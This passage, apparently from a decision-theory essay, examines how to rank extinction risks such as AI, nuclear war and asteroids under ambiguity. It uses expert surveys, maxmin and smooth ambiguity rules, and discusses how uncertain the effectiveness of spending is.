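Such differences are common because researchers tend to use different methods for different hazards. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. Researchers extrapolated from past events for asteroids and volcanoes. For AI and nuclear war, they used opinion surveys and fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the failures that could cause it. Beard and colleagues think researchers could apply most methods to far more hazards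 than they do now.

The analyst should therefore construct the set of priors in the same way for every risk she compares, with the same panel size, trim, response format and level of detail. If she uses the medians, the upper probability is 3% for AI and 0.55% for nuclear war. If she uses the middle 90% of answers, it is 37% for AI and 4% for nuclear war. AI ranks first either way. But if she used the medians for AI and the middle 90% of answers for nuclear war, she would compare 3% with 4% and rank nuclear war first.

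Using the same construction for every risk does not remove every distortion. Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very small probabilities, but he still thinks it's important to record how the estimates compare. A shared bias leaves the ranking intact only if it multiplies every risk by about the same factor. If people overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a much larger factor than a 5% risk, a survey will make the risk from asteroids look too close to the risk from AI.

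The rule also works poorly when hazards have different kinds of data. Replacing the asteroid record with a survey would throw away good evidence, while using only the historical record for nuclear war would leave an upper probability of 95%. As a compromise, the analyst can use the same final step for every hazard, showing one panel the best record or model for each and then asking every member for her own lower and upper probability of extinction. An informative record can then narrow the answers. Panel members will know some hazards better than others, so the analyst should also check whether the ranking holds under a second construction.

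### Uncertainty about whether spending works

So far each measure has removed a known fraction *r* of the risk. If *r* is ambiguous too, and any *r* can go with any *p*, the expected loss after spending, (1 − r)pL, is greatest when *p* is highest and *r* is lowest. Under maxmin, the measure is therefore worth

lowest r × highest p × L.

In the example with one narrow and one wide risk, suppose the measure against the narrow risk is certain to remove a tenth of it, while the measure against the wide risk removes between nothing and a fifth. The first measure is then worth 1.1 and the second is worth nothing, which reverses the ranking. The wide risk ranks first only if its measure is certain to remove more than 1.1% of it.

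The nuclear study shows how large this second ambiguity can be. The median expert thought a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 51%. In absolute terms, the middle half ran from 0.02 to 4.4 percentage points, a ratio of 220, compared with 18.5 for the risk itself.

A government cannot buy such a network alone, because other countries have to join. Williams and colleagues asked how much spending $500 million on a non-profit campaign would raise the probability of adoption. The median rose from 15% to 25% among experts, and from 10% to 18% among superforecasters. Multiplying these increases by the median reductions in risk, 0.85 and 0.1 percentage points, suggests that the money would cut the risk by about 0.085 points according to the experts and 0.008 according to the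 superforecasters. The result is rough because it combines medians from different questions. Still, these reductions differ by a factor of about ten, compared with a factor of five between the two groups' median estimates of the risk.

Some measures might do harm. For example, 8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought that ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would increase the risk. If the set includes their view, the lowest *r* is negative and maxmin rejects the policy, even if it costs nothing.

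Under maxmin, ambiguity about a danger increases spending on it, while ambiguity about the remedy reduces that spending. Poorly understood hazards often involve both kinds of ambiguity. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, and they list no measures for responding to or recovering from an AI catastrophe because its possible forms are so uncertain. An analyst who records ambiguity about the danger but uses a single figure for the remedy will give these hazards too high a priority.

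### Does maxmin reward ignorance?

In the first example, the government would pay up to 10 to reduce the wide risk and only 1.1 to reduce the narrow one, although its best estimate for both is 1%. Critics can object that the money goes to the hazard researchers have studied least. An agency could lose funding by showing that its hazard is less dangerous than the worst estimates suggest.

One reply is that when a risk is poorly understood, money should go to research before protection. Willis and colleagues recommend federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty, and detailed plans for hazards where the evidence is good enough. Suppose each measure costs 5, and a study could reveal whether the wide risk is 0.1% or 10%. A decision maker who gives 10% a weight of 1 in 11 has an average estimate of 1%, and would not buy the measure without the study. The study gives her a 1 in 11 chance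 of a net gain of 5, so she would pay up to about 0.45 for it. She would pay nothing for a study of the narrow risk, because no probability in its range would make the measure worth buying.

Plain maxmin does not support this reply. A maxmin chooser already buys the measure against the wide risk, and in her worst case the study only confirms that she should. Paying for the study makes that case worse, so she refuses it at any price. Savage's rule, which minimises the largest shortfall from the best available choice, would justify paying up to 4.9 for the study, the most she could waste on protection she did not need.

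Smooth rules can reduce the extra money for the wide risk without removing it. If the weight on 10% is still 1 in 11 and φ is a straight line, both measures are worth 1. If φ(x) = −e^(−0.01x), which is a tenth as curved as the earlier function, the measure against the wide risk is worth 2.1, about twice as much as the measure against the narrow risk. With the earlier function it is worth nearly 10, as under maxmin.

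Hill's confidence-based rule limits the extra money to decisions with high stakes. For a small project, the government could use a narrower set of probabilities around 1% for the more uncertain risk and treat the two risks almost equally. The rule helps less with large programmes against extinction, where the stakes are high.

Another response is to give up ambiguity aversion. *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) argues that ambiguity aversion is irrational or unreasonable in sequences of choices, where it can lower the value of an option merely because the second stage is ambiguous. Someone who accepts this argument would rank the two risks by their weighted averages and would need to justify the weights.

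The objection is strongest when an agency could have learned more and chose not to. It is weaker when the uncertainty remains after a serious effort, because a real possibility that the probability is 10% is a reason for protection that doesn't apply to the risk with the narrower range of probabilities. The government can partly remove the bad incentive by funding research separately and promising not to cut an agency's research budget for reporting good news.

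Comparing risks side by side can also change how people react to ambiguity. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that people who priced both an ambiguous bet and one with known odds offered less for the ambiguous bet, but that the gap largely disappeared when separate groups priced one bet each. They called this the comparative ignorance effect. A policymaker who sees AI listed beside asteroids may likewise react more strongly to the width of the AI interval than if she saw it alone. The government could ask a separate group of officials to decide the most they would pay for each measure before anyone sees the combined table. If the ranking changes once the officials see all the risks together, they should have to give a reason for the change other than the contrast in widths.
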